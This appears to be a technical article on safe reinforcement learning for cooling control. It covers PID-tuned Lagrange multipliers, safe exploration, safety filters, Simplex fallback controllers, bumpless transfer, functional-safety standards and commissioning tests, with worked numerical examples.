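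Raising the integral gain to 0.1 without a proportional term also removed the oscillations, but the policy earned less reward. The multiplier jumped between its extremes, so the policy often trained almost entirely on reward or almost entirely on cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a separate test.

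The units of the reward also affect tuning. If an engineer changes the energy price in the reward from dollars to cents, the reward becomes 100 times larger, and the same multiplier has a hundredth of its former effect. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost's contribution to each policy update to the same size as the reward's. On a simple navigation task, training was then almost identical whether they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10.

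### Later tests of the method

The method is still used, for example to train a vehicle controller in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). Its main drawback, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, is that it adds gains to tune.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared the plain multiplier, the PID version and their own method, ADRC. They measured how much of the training violated the cost limit. These are some of their results with three standard learning algorithms:

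| Task and learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Pushing a box, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| Driving to a goal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Driving to a goal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| Driving to a goal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

PID lowered the violation rate in seven of the eight combinations tested, although results varied widely between runs. ADRC did best in all eight. It starts with a limit equal to the current cost and tightens it gradually, as an operator might ramp a setpoint. After the ramp, its formula has the same three terms as a PID controller, so its advantage must come from the ramp and the choice of gains. On the driving task with PPO, removing the ramp raised ADRC's violation rate from 33 to 65 percent, compared with 79 percent for PID.

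Zhang and colleagues describe ADRC as robust to its settings, and every setting they tried beat PID. But ADRC still needs tuning, because changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent.

Spoor and colleagues judged PID less favorably. They tested eight tasks at two cost limits each, with ten runs per case, and no update rule was consistently best. The average cost exceeded its limit in 4 of the 16 cases with the plain multiplier and in 7 with the PID rule. But they tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, the proportional term adds only 0.001 to the multiplier when the cost exceeds its limit by 10. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 250 times stronger after adjusting for how the two studies scaled costs. The comparison therefore shows that this setting,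 which Spoor and colleagues describe as the most common in practice, can perform poorly, but it is weak evidence against a well-tuned PID rule.

Tuning is harder with several constraints at once. *LOCU* (2026) tried various PID gains on such a task and found that only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, held the costs fairly steadily at their limits. A cooling plant may have limits on temperature, humidity and pressure, so its developers should tune the gains with all these limits active.

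### Keeping the multiplier from winding up

The PID rule damps oscillation, but its stored sum I can still grow without limit during a long violation. The simplest remedy is a cap on λ. OmniSafe, a widely used software library, lists a maximum penalty among the settings in its *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation, and Spoor and colleagues set it to 100. By the table above, a cap of 10 would reduce the penalty's influence only slightly and allow a much faster recovery, provided the task never needs a higher multiplier. The cap has to apply to the stored sum as well, or the sum will keep growing after λ reaches its limit.

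Centorrino and colleagues' rule does this automatically. With z as the stored value and T as a time constant in updates, a step-by-step version with an upper cap added is:

λ[k] = K_P g[k] + z[k], limited to the range from 0 to λmax

z[k+1] = z[k] + (λ[k] − z[k])/T

This is the back-calculation filter from Svedlund and colleagues' truck controller, and it keeps z from growing past the cap. Centorrino and colleagues prove convergence only for convex problems, so their proof does not cover neural network training.

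Another remedy resets λ to zero as soon as the policy meets its limit. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) warn that a noisy cost estimate can trigger the reset by mistake. They recommend a PI rule instead. In their tests on a small classification problem, only the PI rule reached the correct multipliers, while common optimizers with momentum kept oscillating.

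*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum of violations with a weighted average of recent ones. The average can't exceed the largest violation, which limits windup, but losing the integral action leaves a steady-state error. If the task needs a multiplier of 2 and K_P + K_I is 0.5, the violation settles at 4.

A multiplier without memory has the same weakness. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exact multiplier for a fixed policy is bang-bang, meaning it is zero below the limit and at its maximum above it. Adding a squared penalty on the multiplier, λ, makes it rise in proportion to the violation instead. Their method also gives weight to the costs of the most rewarding trials, so the penalty can start before the average cost reaches its limit. The method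 then meets the limit exactly only if one of its settings matches the task.

### What a limit on average cost permits

A policy can meet its limit on average and still violate it badly on some days. If the hotel allows an average of five warm steps a day, a policy may cause none for nine days and 50 on the tenth, which is more than four hours above 26 °C.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.98, a warm step 100 steps into an episode, or a little over eight hours, counts only 13 percent as much as one at the start. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by limiting the undiscounted total per episode.

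Designers can instead limit the chance of a violation by giving each day a score of 1 if it contains any warm step and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.01 on the average score then allows one such day in a hundred. But the multiplier becomes unreliable when violations are this rare. A policy exactly at the limit has a 37 percent chance of no violations in 100 simulated days, and the rule would then lower the penalty even though the policy had not improved.

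A separate limit for every state is stricter, but requires a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks make the oscillations worse, partly because they also penalize safe states close to dangerous ones.

Averages over training runs can hide failures too. On one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks with a limit of 25, the PID rule gave an average cost of 16.8 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some of those runs must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one. Whatever limit is used in training, the developer has to test the particular policy that will go into service.

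A controller that meets the limit in the simulator has little margin on the plant. Saving energy makes rooms warmer, so training tends to push the constrained quantity right up to its limit. If a coil then gets dirty, that quantity exceeds the limit. The multiplier can't correct this because it operates only during training. Enforcing a limit at every step requires a run-time check on commands.

### Exploring safely on the real process

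The violation rates in Zhang and colleagues' table would be unacceptable on a working plant, where a controller has to try new commands without breaking limits as it learns. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this at Google for data-center cooling, described in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*. The method starts from a nominal safe command, which keeps the process within its limits if held indefinitely. In a data center, this can be high fan speed and high water flow, which is safe but expensive.

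The method fits a linear model of the process and expands the permitted commands as the model improves:

1. Fit the model to the data so far and compute a bound on its error that holds with 95 percent confidence.
2. Find the largest region around the safe command in which no sequence of commands would break a limit, even under the worst model within the error bound.
3. Try random commands within that region.
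4. Add the new data and repeat.

The check has to cover a whole sequence of commands because a command's effects can arrive late. Lu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 1. After the first command, the measured value is 0.25, well within the limit. But that command also raises the value to 1.125 at the next step, whatever the second command is.

They tested the method on a simulated fan coil, a unit that cools air with chilled water. The model had five state variables, two commands (fan speed and water flow) and a 30-second time step. Each safety check covered the next 20 steps, or ten minutes. If the model's error exceeded about 2 percent, the permitted region shrank to the nominal command alone. The controller can't learn the effect of changing a command while holding it fixed, so the method needs a small starting region that engineers already trust.

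Exploration was slow. After 20,000 steps, equivalent to almost seven days on one fan coil, the method had reduced the error bound to 0.0305. When it also built regions around other commands it had found to be safe, the bound fell to 0.0224. The model's actual error was then only 0.0045, a fifth of the bound, so the method was probably still forbidding many safe commands. Lu and colleagues point out that a data center can explore on many fan coils at once and doesn't need an accurate model of conditions that a good controller would never reach.

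The procedure's safety guarantee is weaker than it appears. The experiments checked only the expected temperature, and if that is exactly at the limit, random noise pushes the real temperature over the limit about half the time. The search for the worst model is also approximate, so it can miss a dangerous case. For a real plant, engineers should add a margin for noise and keep an independent check on the temperature.

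If the safe command is maximum fan speed and maximum water flow, the equipment can execute only a quarter of the commands in a circular region around it. The log has to record the executed commands rather than the requested ones. Otherwise, the model will learn from requests beyond the limit that extra flow has little effect, and will underestimate how much the room warms when the valve closes.

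## Checking commands, falling back and handing over

Software can keep an unsafe command from reaching the actuator either with a safety filter, which replaces the command with a nearby safe one and leaves the policy in charge, or with a fallback controller, which takes over completely.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that meeting a limit now does not guarantee meeting it later. A room at 25.9 °C meets a limit of 26 °C, but if it is warming quickly, it may pass the limit whatever the controller commands. Safety filters differ mainly in how far ahead they check.

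### Projection onto a safe set

The simplest filter uses a model to predict the result of the requested command v. If the result would break a limit, the filter searches for the closest command u that would not:

minimize ‖u − v‖² subject to T(u) ≤ Tmax

Here ‖u − v‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the actuators' commands, and T(u) is the predicted temperature at the end of the control period. This projects the command onto the set of safe commands.

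For example, a data hall might settle at the temperature of its supply air plus 50/f, where f is the airflow in kg/s. The policy requests air at 24 °C and a flow of 5 kg/s, which would bring the hall to 34 °C, 2 °C above its limit. Near this point, adding 1 kg/s of airflow cools the hall by about 2 °C, and making the supply air 1 °C colder cools it by 1 °C. A filter with a linear model therefore changes the request to 23.6 °C and 5.8 kg/s. The hall still ends up at 32.2 °C, because each extra unit of airflow cools less than the one before. The result also depends on the units, since the formula treats changes of 1 °C and 1 kg/s as equally large, so designers should scale the commands first.

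Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested projection on simulated data centers. A policy chose the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes, with a target of 21 °C for the hall and a limit of 32 °C. They first trained it to imitate a conventional controller's recorded commands. With this pretraining, the policy's reward leveled off after about 50 days of further learning, compared with about 400 days without it. They then let it learn in the simulated hall while a filter corrected its commands, and compared this with reward shaping, which only subtracts a penalty for temperatures outside the desired range. These are the results of 50 days of learning, with counts worked back from published percentages:

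| Method | Violations, approximate | A quarter of violations exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Switch to full cooling after a violation | 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Projection, linear model | 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Projection, heat model that assumes the hall settles within each period | 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Projection, heat model that includes the transient | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The filter's performance depended more on the model than on the projection. With a linear model, the filter reduced the size of violations but didn't make them less frequent. A neural network fitted only to the conventional controller's logs also predicted unsafe temperatures poorly, because the logs contained none. The heat model with the transient, fitted to the same logs, had an average error below 0.9 °C because its equation still holds at temperatures that the logs don't contain.

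When Wang and colleagues replaced the regular daily workload with a recorded one from 4,000 servers, reward shaping led to 3,446 violations and the transient filter to 42. Basing the filter on the steepest recorded rise in server load reduced its violations to 18. This version used 82.2 kW on average, about 3 percent more than the 79.5 kW used with reward shaping. The conventional controller used 110.7 kW, but the saving over it is harder to interpret because it adjusted only the supply temperature and was not designed to save energy.

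These are simulations, like most results in this field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 control studies on data-center energy from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production facility.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the process may approach a limit. Let h be the distance to the limit, positive on the safe side. Schoellig and colleagues give a condition whose simplest form is:

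h[k+1] − h[k] ≥ −α h[k], with α between 0 and 1

The distance to the limit may shrink by at most the fraction α in each step. With α = 0.2, a room 2 °C below its limit may warm by at most 0.4 °C in the next step, and a room 0.5 °C below it by at most 0.1 °C. Of the commands that meet this condition, the filter again picks the one closest to the requested command.

In the cooling process from the first section, suppose the room may get no more than 2 °C warmer than its setpoint. The cooling y then has to stay at or above 0.6, so h = y − 0.6. Substituting the process equation with α = 0.2 turns the condition into a rule for the valve:

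u ≥ 1.2 − y

If y is 0.7 and the policy commands the valve to close, the filter opens it to 0.5. At the limit, the minimum opening is 0.6, which is just enough to hold the process there.

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, tested such a filter on a simulated aircraft with four control surfaces. The controller tried to raise the nose to an angle of 22.3 degrees to the airflow, past the limit of 13.8 degrees. Without the filter, the angle reached 23.6 degrees. With it, the angle stayed within the limit at every recorded instant. The filter changed 1,088 of 2,200 commands, about the number of steps in the 11 seconds when the target was above the limit. The controller had no integral term, so the test could not reveal any windup that a long intervention might cause.

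### When the actuator responds too slowly

A filter can demand a correction that the actuator cannot deliver. Suppose heat enters a room fast enough to warm it by 0.5 °C per minute. Cooling removes 0.2 °C per minute and can grow by only 0.1 each minute. Even if cooling starts to grow immediately, it takes three minutes to match the heat. The room warms at 0.3 °C per minute at first and at zero by the end, so it gains 0.45 °C before it turns. In general:

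rise before turning = d²/(2R)

where d is the present rate of warming and R is the fastest growth in cooling. A filter that waits until the room is less than 0.45 °C from its limit acts too late. Doubling the rate of warming quadruples the rise, to 1.8 °C. A five-minute control interval can add another 1.5 °C to the original rise, because the room may warm for that long before the next command. If the largest possible cooling is below 0.5 °C per minute, no margin is large enough while the heat lasts.

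The setting of α decides whether a barrier filter leaves enough room. For a filter that runs continuously, α is a rate per minute, and the room may warm no faster than α times its distance from the limit:

| α per minute | Distance from the limit at which the filter first acts | Growth in cooling it then demands, per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 °C | 0.3 | The room exceeds its limit by 0.15 °C |
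| 0.5 | 0.6 °C | 0.15 | The room stays within its limit, but no command meets the condition for two minutes |
| 1/3 | 0.9 °C | 0.1 | The actuator can always meet the condition |

When no available command meets the condition, engineers call the filter infeasible. Autenrieb and colleagues give an exact test for a single condition. The software calculates the total effect of moving every actuator to the most helpful position it can reach in the next step. If that total is too small, no safe command exists. For example, with α = 0.5 and the room 0.2 °C from its limit, the filter requires cooling of 0.4, but the actuator can reach only 0.3 in the next minute.

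*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) computes a similar margin, which is negative when the filter is infeasible and otherwise measures how much control remains. Operators could log this margin and set an alarm on it, because it shrinks before the temperature reaches its limit. A filter that ignores actuator limits and clips its output afterwards does not show when the required control exceeds those limits.

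Limits can also conflict with each other. If the temperature limit requires a valve opening of at least 0.6 and a condensation limit allows at most 0.5, the filter is infeasible even with a perfect actuator. For a class of linear processes, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* how to calculate in advance the region where an allowed command always exists. They also identify conflicts that no choice of the filter's final gain can remove. Anyone approving a barrier filter should ask for this region and check that it covers the conditions on the plant's hottest expected day.

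The software also needs a rule for when no command satisfies every limit. Schoellig and colleagues describe slack variables, which let the filter exceed a limit at a heavy penalty so that it still returns a command. When the computed answer cannot be verified, Autenrieb and colleagues suggest moving every actuator as far as possible in the helpful direction. Either is better than passing on the policy's original command when the optimizer returns an error. In Autenrieb and colleagues' benchmark, one standard optimizer failed on seven of 1,920 problems that did have a solution, all of them close to the actuators' limits, where a filter most needs its solver.

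### Planning a way back to safety

A predictive safety filter approves a command only if a safe plan exists for what comes after it. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter plans N commands, u₀ to u[N−1], and solves this problem:

minimize ‖u₀ − v‖² subject to

- the process model links each planned state to the next
- every planned state and command stays within its limits
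- the last state lies in a region where a known controller can keep the process safe

As in model-predictive control, the filter executes only u₀ and then plans again, and the constraints include the actuator's rate limit.

A version called shielding needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup maneuver instead of searching for a plan. In the room with a 26 °C limit, the backup could be to increase cooling as fast as possible. If the room is at 25.5 °C and the policy's command would keep cooling at 0.2 for another minute, the room would reach 25.8 °C. It would then rise another 0.45 °C during the backup, to 26.25 °C, so the filter rejects the command and starts the backup immediately. At 25.2 °C, the same command leads to a peak of 25.95 °C, so the filter allows it. The simulation has to cover at least four minutes, because the command lasts one minute and cooling then needs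 three more to catch up.

A car can end its backup maneuver by stopping, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses this as the safe end state for its simulated cars. A cooling plant instead has to end in a state that provides enough cooling for the largest expected heat load, because turning the equipment off lets the room heat up.

Planning at every step can take a lot of computation. *SAFTER* (2026) checks 120 directions around a vehicle at 20 future moments, or 2,400 conditions per command. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) avoids this computation by learning a barrier function from simulated trajectories along the edge of the safe region. In a test on a real car, a human driver tried to race around an oval track. Its filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), slowed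 the car before a turn and kept it on the track. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

A predictive filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. In the simulations in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), a learned policy could take more than one route to its goal. When a wall blocked one route, filters that predicted one or two seconds ahead and stayed close to that route stopped the vehicle safely at the wall. With a filter that could choose between the policy's routes, the vehicle reached a goal on the other side.

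The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a related weakness in these filters, which check whether the backup could recover after the policy's next command but don't account for what the policy itself would have done. If the backup uses only a valve but the policy would also have sped up a fan, the filter intervenes too early. A stronger backup reduces these interventions without loosening any limit.

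### Chattering at the boundary

A policy that saves energy tends to run the plant close to its limits, where the filter is most active. Near those limits the command can chatter, meaning that it switches rapidly between the policy's command and the filter's. A filter that sends full cooling whenever it rejects a command causes chattering, because full cooling moves the room away from the limit, the filter lets the policy close the valve again, and the room warms until the next rejection.

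Projection and barrier filters change commands only as much as necessary, which avoids the large jumps, but sensor noise can still make them chatter. In the cooling process, the rule for the valve with α = 0.2 was u ≥ 1.2 − y. With α = 1, which only requires the next step to be within the limit, the rule becomes u ≥ 6 − 9y. A sensor error of 0.1 °C then moves the valve by 9 percent of its travel instead of 1 percent. However, the filter with α = 0.2 intervenes much earlier and keeps the valve at least 40 percent open even at the setpoint.

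Noise causes more trouble when the barrier depends on a rate of change, as in the aircraft example. If two readings taken a minute apart can each be wrong by 0.1 °C, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.2 °C per minute. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that such noise can saturate the actuators of standard barrier filters. Smoothing the measurements reduces the chatter but, according to the study, also weakens the safety guarantee. If smoothing delays the reading by two minutes in a room that warms by 0.3 °C per minute, the true temperature is 0.6 °C higher than the filter's input, so the safety margin has to grow by that amount.

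In *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators*, Sabelhaus, Patterson and colleagues (2022) cap the commands sent to a robot limb that bends when electric current heats wires inside it. The wires can overheat if something blocks the limb. The supervisor executes either the main controller's command or the largest command that lets the wire close only a set fraction of the gap to its temperature limit, whichever is smaller, so the command doesn't jump when the cap takes effect. On the real limb, this prevented overheating during contact with obstacles and people. The supervisor can always meet its limit by switching the heating off, whereas a cooling plant has to cool harder to stay safe and can therefore saturate.

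### Policies that never learn about the filter

A policy trained with a filter in place can fail to learn to avoid unsafe commands. In the cooling example, when y is 0.7, requests of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 all result in a valve opening of 0.5, so they earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't steer the policy towards requesting 0.5. The same kind of flat region in the reward causes action windup at an actuator limit. The policy may keep requesting a closed valve for years without any visible effect, until someone loosens the filter or switches it off and the valve closes.

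*FAITH* (2026) tested leaving the filter's effect on commands out of training. The policy earned less reward because it had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy produced more unsafe commands, and the data from these made the study's filter, a learned network, harder to train.

As with clipped commands, the training data should contain the executed command. A penalty on the gap between the requested and executed commands gives the policy a training signal to leave the flat region. Because these data contain few unsafe commands, the critic may also overestimate the value of such commands, and the penalty helps counter this.

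This correction, like the penalty against action windup, acts only during training, so it does not replace anti-windup in the running controller. A fixed PI controller behind a filter needs only back-calculation, a policy without memory needs only the training signal, and a policy with an integrator or a recurrent state needs both.

For either purpose, the executed command has to be taken after the last check in the chain. If a filter holds the valve at 0.75 while the controller requests 0.9, an anti-windup rule that checks only the position limits does nothing, as with the rate-limited valve.

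### The fallback controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch selects which one is active. In cooling, the simple controller is usually the conventional one that previously ran the plant, as in the trials at sites served by the equipment maker Trane. Lakhani and colleagues applied the same idea to tuning, with a supervisor that reverted to cautious PID gains when the error grew too large.

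The switch to full cooling in Wang and colleagues' table is a weak form of Simplex controller. It waited until the hall had exceeded its limit, then supplied the coldest air available, at 10 °C, and the highest airflow for the next period. Compared with reward shaping, violations fell by almost 30 percent, and the 75th percentile of their size fell by about half. In a data center with a different kind of cooling system, violations fell by about 36 percent but were nearly as large. The policy trained this way used more power in later testing than the policies trained with heat-model filters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that frequent interruptions can slow learning.

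The test mainly shows that switching after the violation is too late, so it provides little evidence about how Simplex performs when the switch happens in time. To switch in time, the threshold has to allow for how much the temperature will still rise before it starts to fall. In the room with a one-minute control interval, the temperature rises 0.3 °C during one more minute under the policy and another 0.45 °C under the backup, so the switch has to happen at 25.25 °C to stay within a limit of 26 °C. If the heat load can increase during those minutes, the threshold has to be even lower.

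Temperature is only one reason to switch. The supervisor should also give control to the fallback when:

- a sensor fails, freezes or leaves its plausible range
- the policy's computer misses its deadline for a new command
- the actuator's position does not follow the executed command
- the safety filter is infeasible, or has changed most commands over the past hour
- the measurements lie outside the range covered in training

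*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) screens policies in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with plant data. A plant still needs these checks for faults that arise later. The fallback also needs regular tests, because a controller that has not run for a year may have outdated settings or a disconnected output.

### Hysteresis and dwell times

With a single threshold at 25.25 °C, a temperature reading that flickers between 25.2 and 25.3 °C can switch controllers at every check. Hysteresis uses two thresholds, so the fallback might take over at 25.25 °C and return control only below 24.5 °C. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the sensor noise and larger than the temperature change that a handover causes.

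A dwell time is the minimum time the fallback must run before the learned controller may return. It lets the process settle and prevents the instability that rapid switching can cause, just as rapidly changing PID gains can. The dwell time should be long compared with the process lag. It should apply only to the return, because a switch to the fallback must never be delayed.

A dwell time of 30 minutes still allows up to 48 takeovers a day. If the policy keeps driving the plant back to the threshold, the cause is probably a dirty coil, a failed sensor or a changed load, and giving the policy another try will not fix it. The supervisor can lock the learned controller out after, say, three takeovers in a day and let an operator decide when to restore it.

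### Bumpless transfer

The two controllers will often want different commands at the moment of handover. Bumpless transfer sets the stored state of the incoming controller so that its first command equals the present one. For the PI law in the first section, with u₀ as the present command, the stored term just before the first step has to be:

I = u₀ − (Kp + Ki) e

In the cooling example, suppose a policy has been saving energy by holding the valve at 0.7, which leaves the room 1 °C warmer than the fallback's setpoint. The error is 0.1, and the fallback has gains of 2 and 0.5. The outcome of the handover depends on what happened to its stored term in the meantime:

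| Treatment of the stored term | First command after handover |
|---|---|
| It accumulated the error for 100 steps in the background, without anti-windup | 1, and the valve stays fully open for 50 steps |
| The software reset it to zero | 0.25 |
| Back-calculation tracked the executed command in the background (Tt = 4) | 0.9 |
| The software matched it at the moment of handover (I = 0.45) | 0.7 |

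If one step is five minutes, the wound-up fallback keeps the valve fully open for more than four hours and makes the room almost 2 °C too cold. Resetting the integral term to zero closes most of the valve while the room is already too warm. Background tracking still leaves a jump of 0.2 because the persistent error offsets part of the correction. Only matching at handover removes the jump, and the PI controller then brings the room to its setpoint at its normal pace.

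A smooth handover can be the wrong choice in an emergency. Suppose the policy has closed the valve and the room has reached its limit, at y = 0.6. A matched fallback starts from a closed valve and opens it gradually, so the room warms by almost another 1 °C over the next 15 minutes. Opening the valve fully and immediately cools the room from the first step. When a limit is close, the supervisor should go straight to the safe command, then match the PI controller to that command. Bumpless transfer suits planned handovers and faults such as a lost network connection, where the current command is still reasonable.

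The return to the learned controller needs the same care. A policy that outputs changes should start from the fallback's last executed command, and a policy that sets the setpoint of an inner loop should start from the measured value. A recurrent policy should first run for some time on live measurements and the fallback's commands, so that its hidden state reflects the current process. A policy without memory has no state to match, so the software can blend the two commands instead:

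u = (1 − w) × fallback command + w × policy command

with w rising from 0 to 1 over ten steps, for example. During the blend, the fallback's integrator has to track the blended command, or it will wind up against the policy.

### Official guidance

On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that run physical processes. The risks CISA names include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes.

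A safety filter whose model dates from commissioning overestimates the effect of a coil that has since become dirty, so it approves commands that are no longer safe. Engineers should therefore compare the filter's predictions with measurements throughout its service life. Operators under pressure are likely to bypass a filter that chatters or trips without good reason. Logging every bypass and setting it to expire automatically makes it harder for a temporary one to become permanent.

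The summary in NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* lists continuous testing of AI models, oversight mechanisms and the inclusion of AI in incident response plans. For a learned controller, the plan should state who may switch to the fallback, how to switch if the network is down, and who may approve switching back.

### Independent protection layers

Functional-safety standards treat a filter or fallback controller more strictly than its designers might expect. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works whatever caused the accident and whether or not the other safeguards have failed.

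According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the standard allows engineers to credit the basic control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose a dangerous overheating would occur once a year without protection, and the owner accepts it once in a thousand years. Other layers of protection then have to reduce the risk by at least another factor of 100. The standard also limits the control system to two roles in any one accident scenario, and causing the accident counts as one. If the learned controller can cause the overheating, at most one other function of the control system can count as protection against it.

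Even that function has to be independent of the fault. A safety filter is not independent if it runs on the policy's computer and reads the same temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at 22 °C, the policy closes the valve and the filter allows it. A Simplex fallback that uses the same sensor and valve has the same weakness. Kenexis also warns that a control system's hot standby, a second unit ready to take over, does not count as redundancy. A standby running the same program on the same inputs would make the same mistake.

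The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, describes physically separate controllers and wiring for the control and safety systems as normal practice. One reason is that engineers change the control system much more often than the safety system. A learned controller that retrains every night is an extreme case, and separation keeps its updates away from the safety logic. Where the two systems share equipment, the association calls for separate documentation, teams and procedures.

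For a learned cooling controller, an independent layer could be a high-temperature switch with its own sensor, wired to start a standby cooling unit without going through the control network. Wang and colleagues propose a similar final safeguard for data centers, in which temperatures are closely monitored and a standby unit starts when needed, sending cold air into the hot zone. The standby unit would rarely run, so it would use negligible energy.

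## Testing the controller before it takes over

In mild weather, a controller that winds up and one that does not can send the same commands for months, because the valve never reaches its limit. Commissioning tests therefore have to drive the actuator to its limit, hold it there and then release it.

### The test sequence

| Test | How to run it | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint steps | Small and large steps, in both directions | Overshoot, steady-state error, bang-bang commands |
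| Saturating disturbance | Add more heat than a fully open valve can remove, for several hours | A filter or fallback that acts too late |
| Release from saturation | Remove the extra heat at once | Windup in an integrator, a setpoint or a hidden state |
| Slow actuator | Halve the speed of the valve | Windup and oscillation from rate limits |
| Frozen or biased sensor | Repeat the last reading, then add 1 °C to the true one | Missing sensor checks |
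| Added delay | Lengthen the delay until an oscillation no longer dies out | Too little delay margin |
| Forced handover | Switch in both directions, in steady operation and at a limit | A jump in the command, or a standby controller that has wound up |

Engineers can run the saturation tests on a real plant without waiting for a heat wave. If they cap the valve at 70 percent when the room needs 80, the room in the running example settles 1 °C too warm, and any unprotected integrator starts to wind up. They then lift the cap to run the release test. They have to apply the cap upstream of the point where the anti-windup reads the executed command, or a sound controller will fail the test.

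The frozen-sensor test gives different results for controllers with and without memory. Suppose the reading sticks 0.1 °C above the setpoint. The PI controller from the first section adds 0.005 to its stored term at every step, so the valve is fully open after 36 steps, or three hours. The memoryless policy u = r + 2(r − y) opens the valve by only 2 percent of its travel, but it will not respond to a real heat load. Both controllers need a check that the reading still changes. A constant sensor bias is harder to detect. If the sensor reads 1 °C too high, integral action makes the room 1 °C too cold while the logged error is zero, so the test needs a second sensor.

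Building controllers also need a restart test. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated room whose PI loop stayed active during an eight-hour night shutdown. After the restart, the room overshot by more than 6 °C and did not recover within the simulated period. Either back-calculation or disabling the controller overnight kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

### Measures and a worked comparison

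Five measures cover most of what these tests can show:

- **Overshoot**, as a percentage of the setpoint step. A disturbance test has no step, so the result is in degrees.
- **Recovery time**, from the moment the actuator can meet the demand again until the measurement enters a tolerance band and stays there.
- **Share of time at a limit**, with a separate count of the steps at a limit after the error has changed sign.
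- **Total command movement**, the sum of |u[k] − u[k−1]| over the test.
- **Constraint violations**, with the largest size and the total duration reported separately.

*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* points out that time-weighted error, which the fusion study used, does not suit a series of setpoint steps. It would penalize errors more heavily just for coming later in the series.

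The following test applies these measures to the cooling process from the first section, with the same gains. The room starts at its setpoint of 0.8. For 48 steps, or four hours, extra heat enters that would warm an uncooled room by another 4 °C:

y[k+1] = 0.9 y[k] + 0.1 (u[k] − 0.4)

Holding the setpoint would take a command of 1.2, so the valve saturates and the room warms to 2 °C above the setpoint. Then the heat stops, and the test continues for another eight hours.

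| Measure | No anti-windup | Conditional integration | Back-calculation (Tt = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest below the set temperature | 2.0 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Recovery to within 0.5 °C | 62 steps | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Share of the test at the limit | 68% | 34% | 35% |
| Steps at the limit with the room already too cold | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Total valve movement, in full strokes | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
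| Steps more than 1 °C too warm | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Steps more than 1 °C too cold | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average temperature error | 0.0 °C | 0.6 °C too warm | 0.6 °C too warm |
| Average valve opening | 93.3% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

Without anti-windup, recovery takes more than five hours (62 steps) instead of 25 minutes. The 62 steps would fall to 9 if recovery time were measured from when the valve left its limit. The warm violations are the same for all three controllers because the valve was too small for the load, so they are a reason to buy more cooling capacity rather than to reject a controller.

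### What averages hide

The worst controller in the table has the best average temperature because its integrator is unprotected. An unprotected integrator returns to its starting value only when the cold errors have cancelled the warm ones, so its average error over the whole episode is zero.

Energy use is barely more informative. If one such afternoon occurs in a month of otherwise steady operation, the valve averages 80.2 percent open without anti-windup and 80.1 percent with it. A squared-error reward is about twice as bad without anti-windup over the twelve-hour test, but the monthly totals differ by only 6 percent if errors of about 0.5 °C are normal for the rest of the month.

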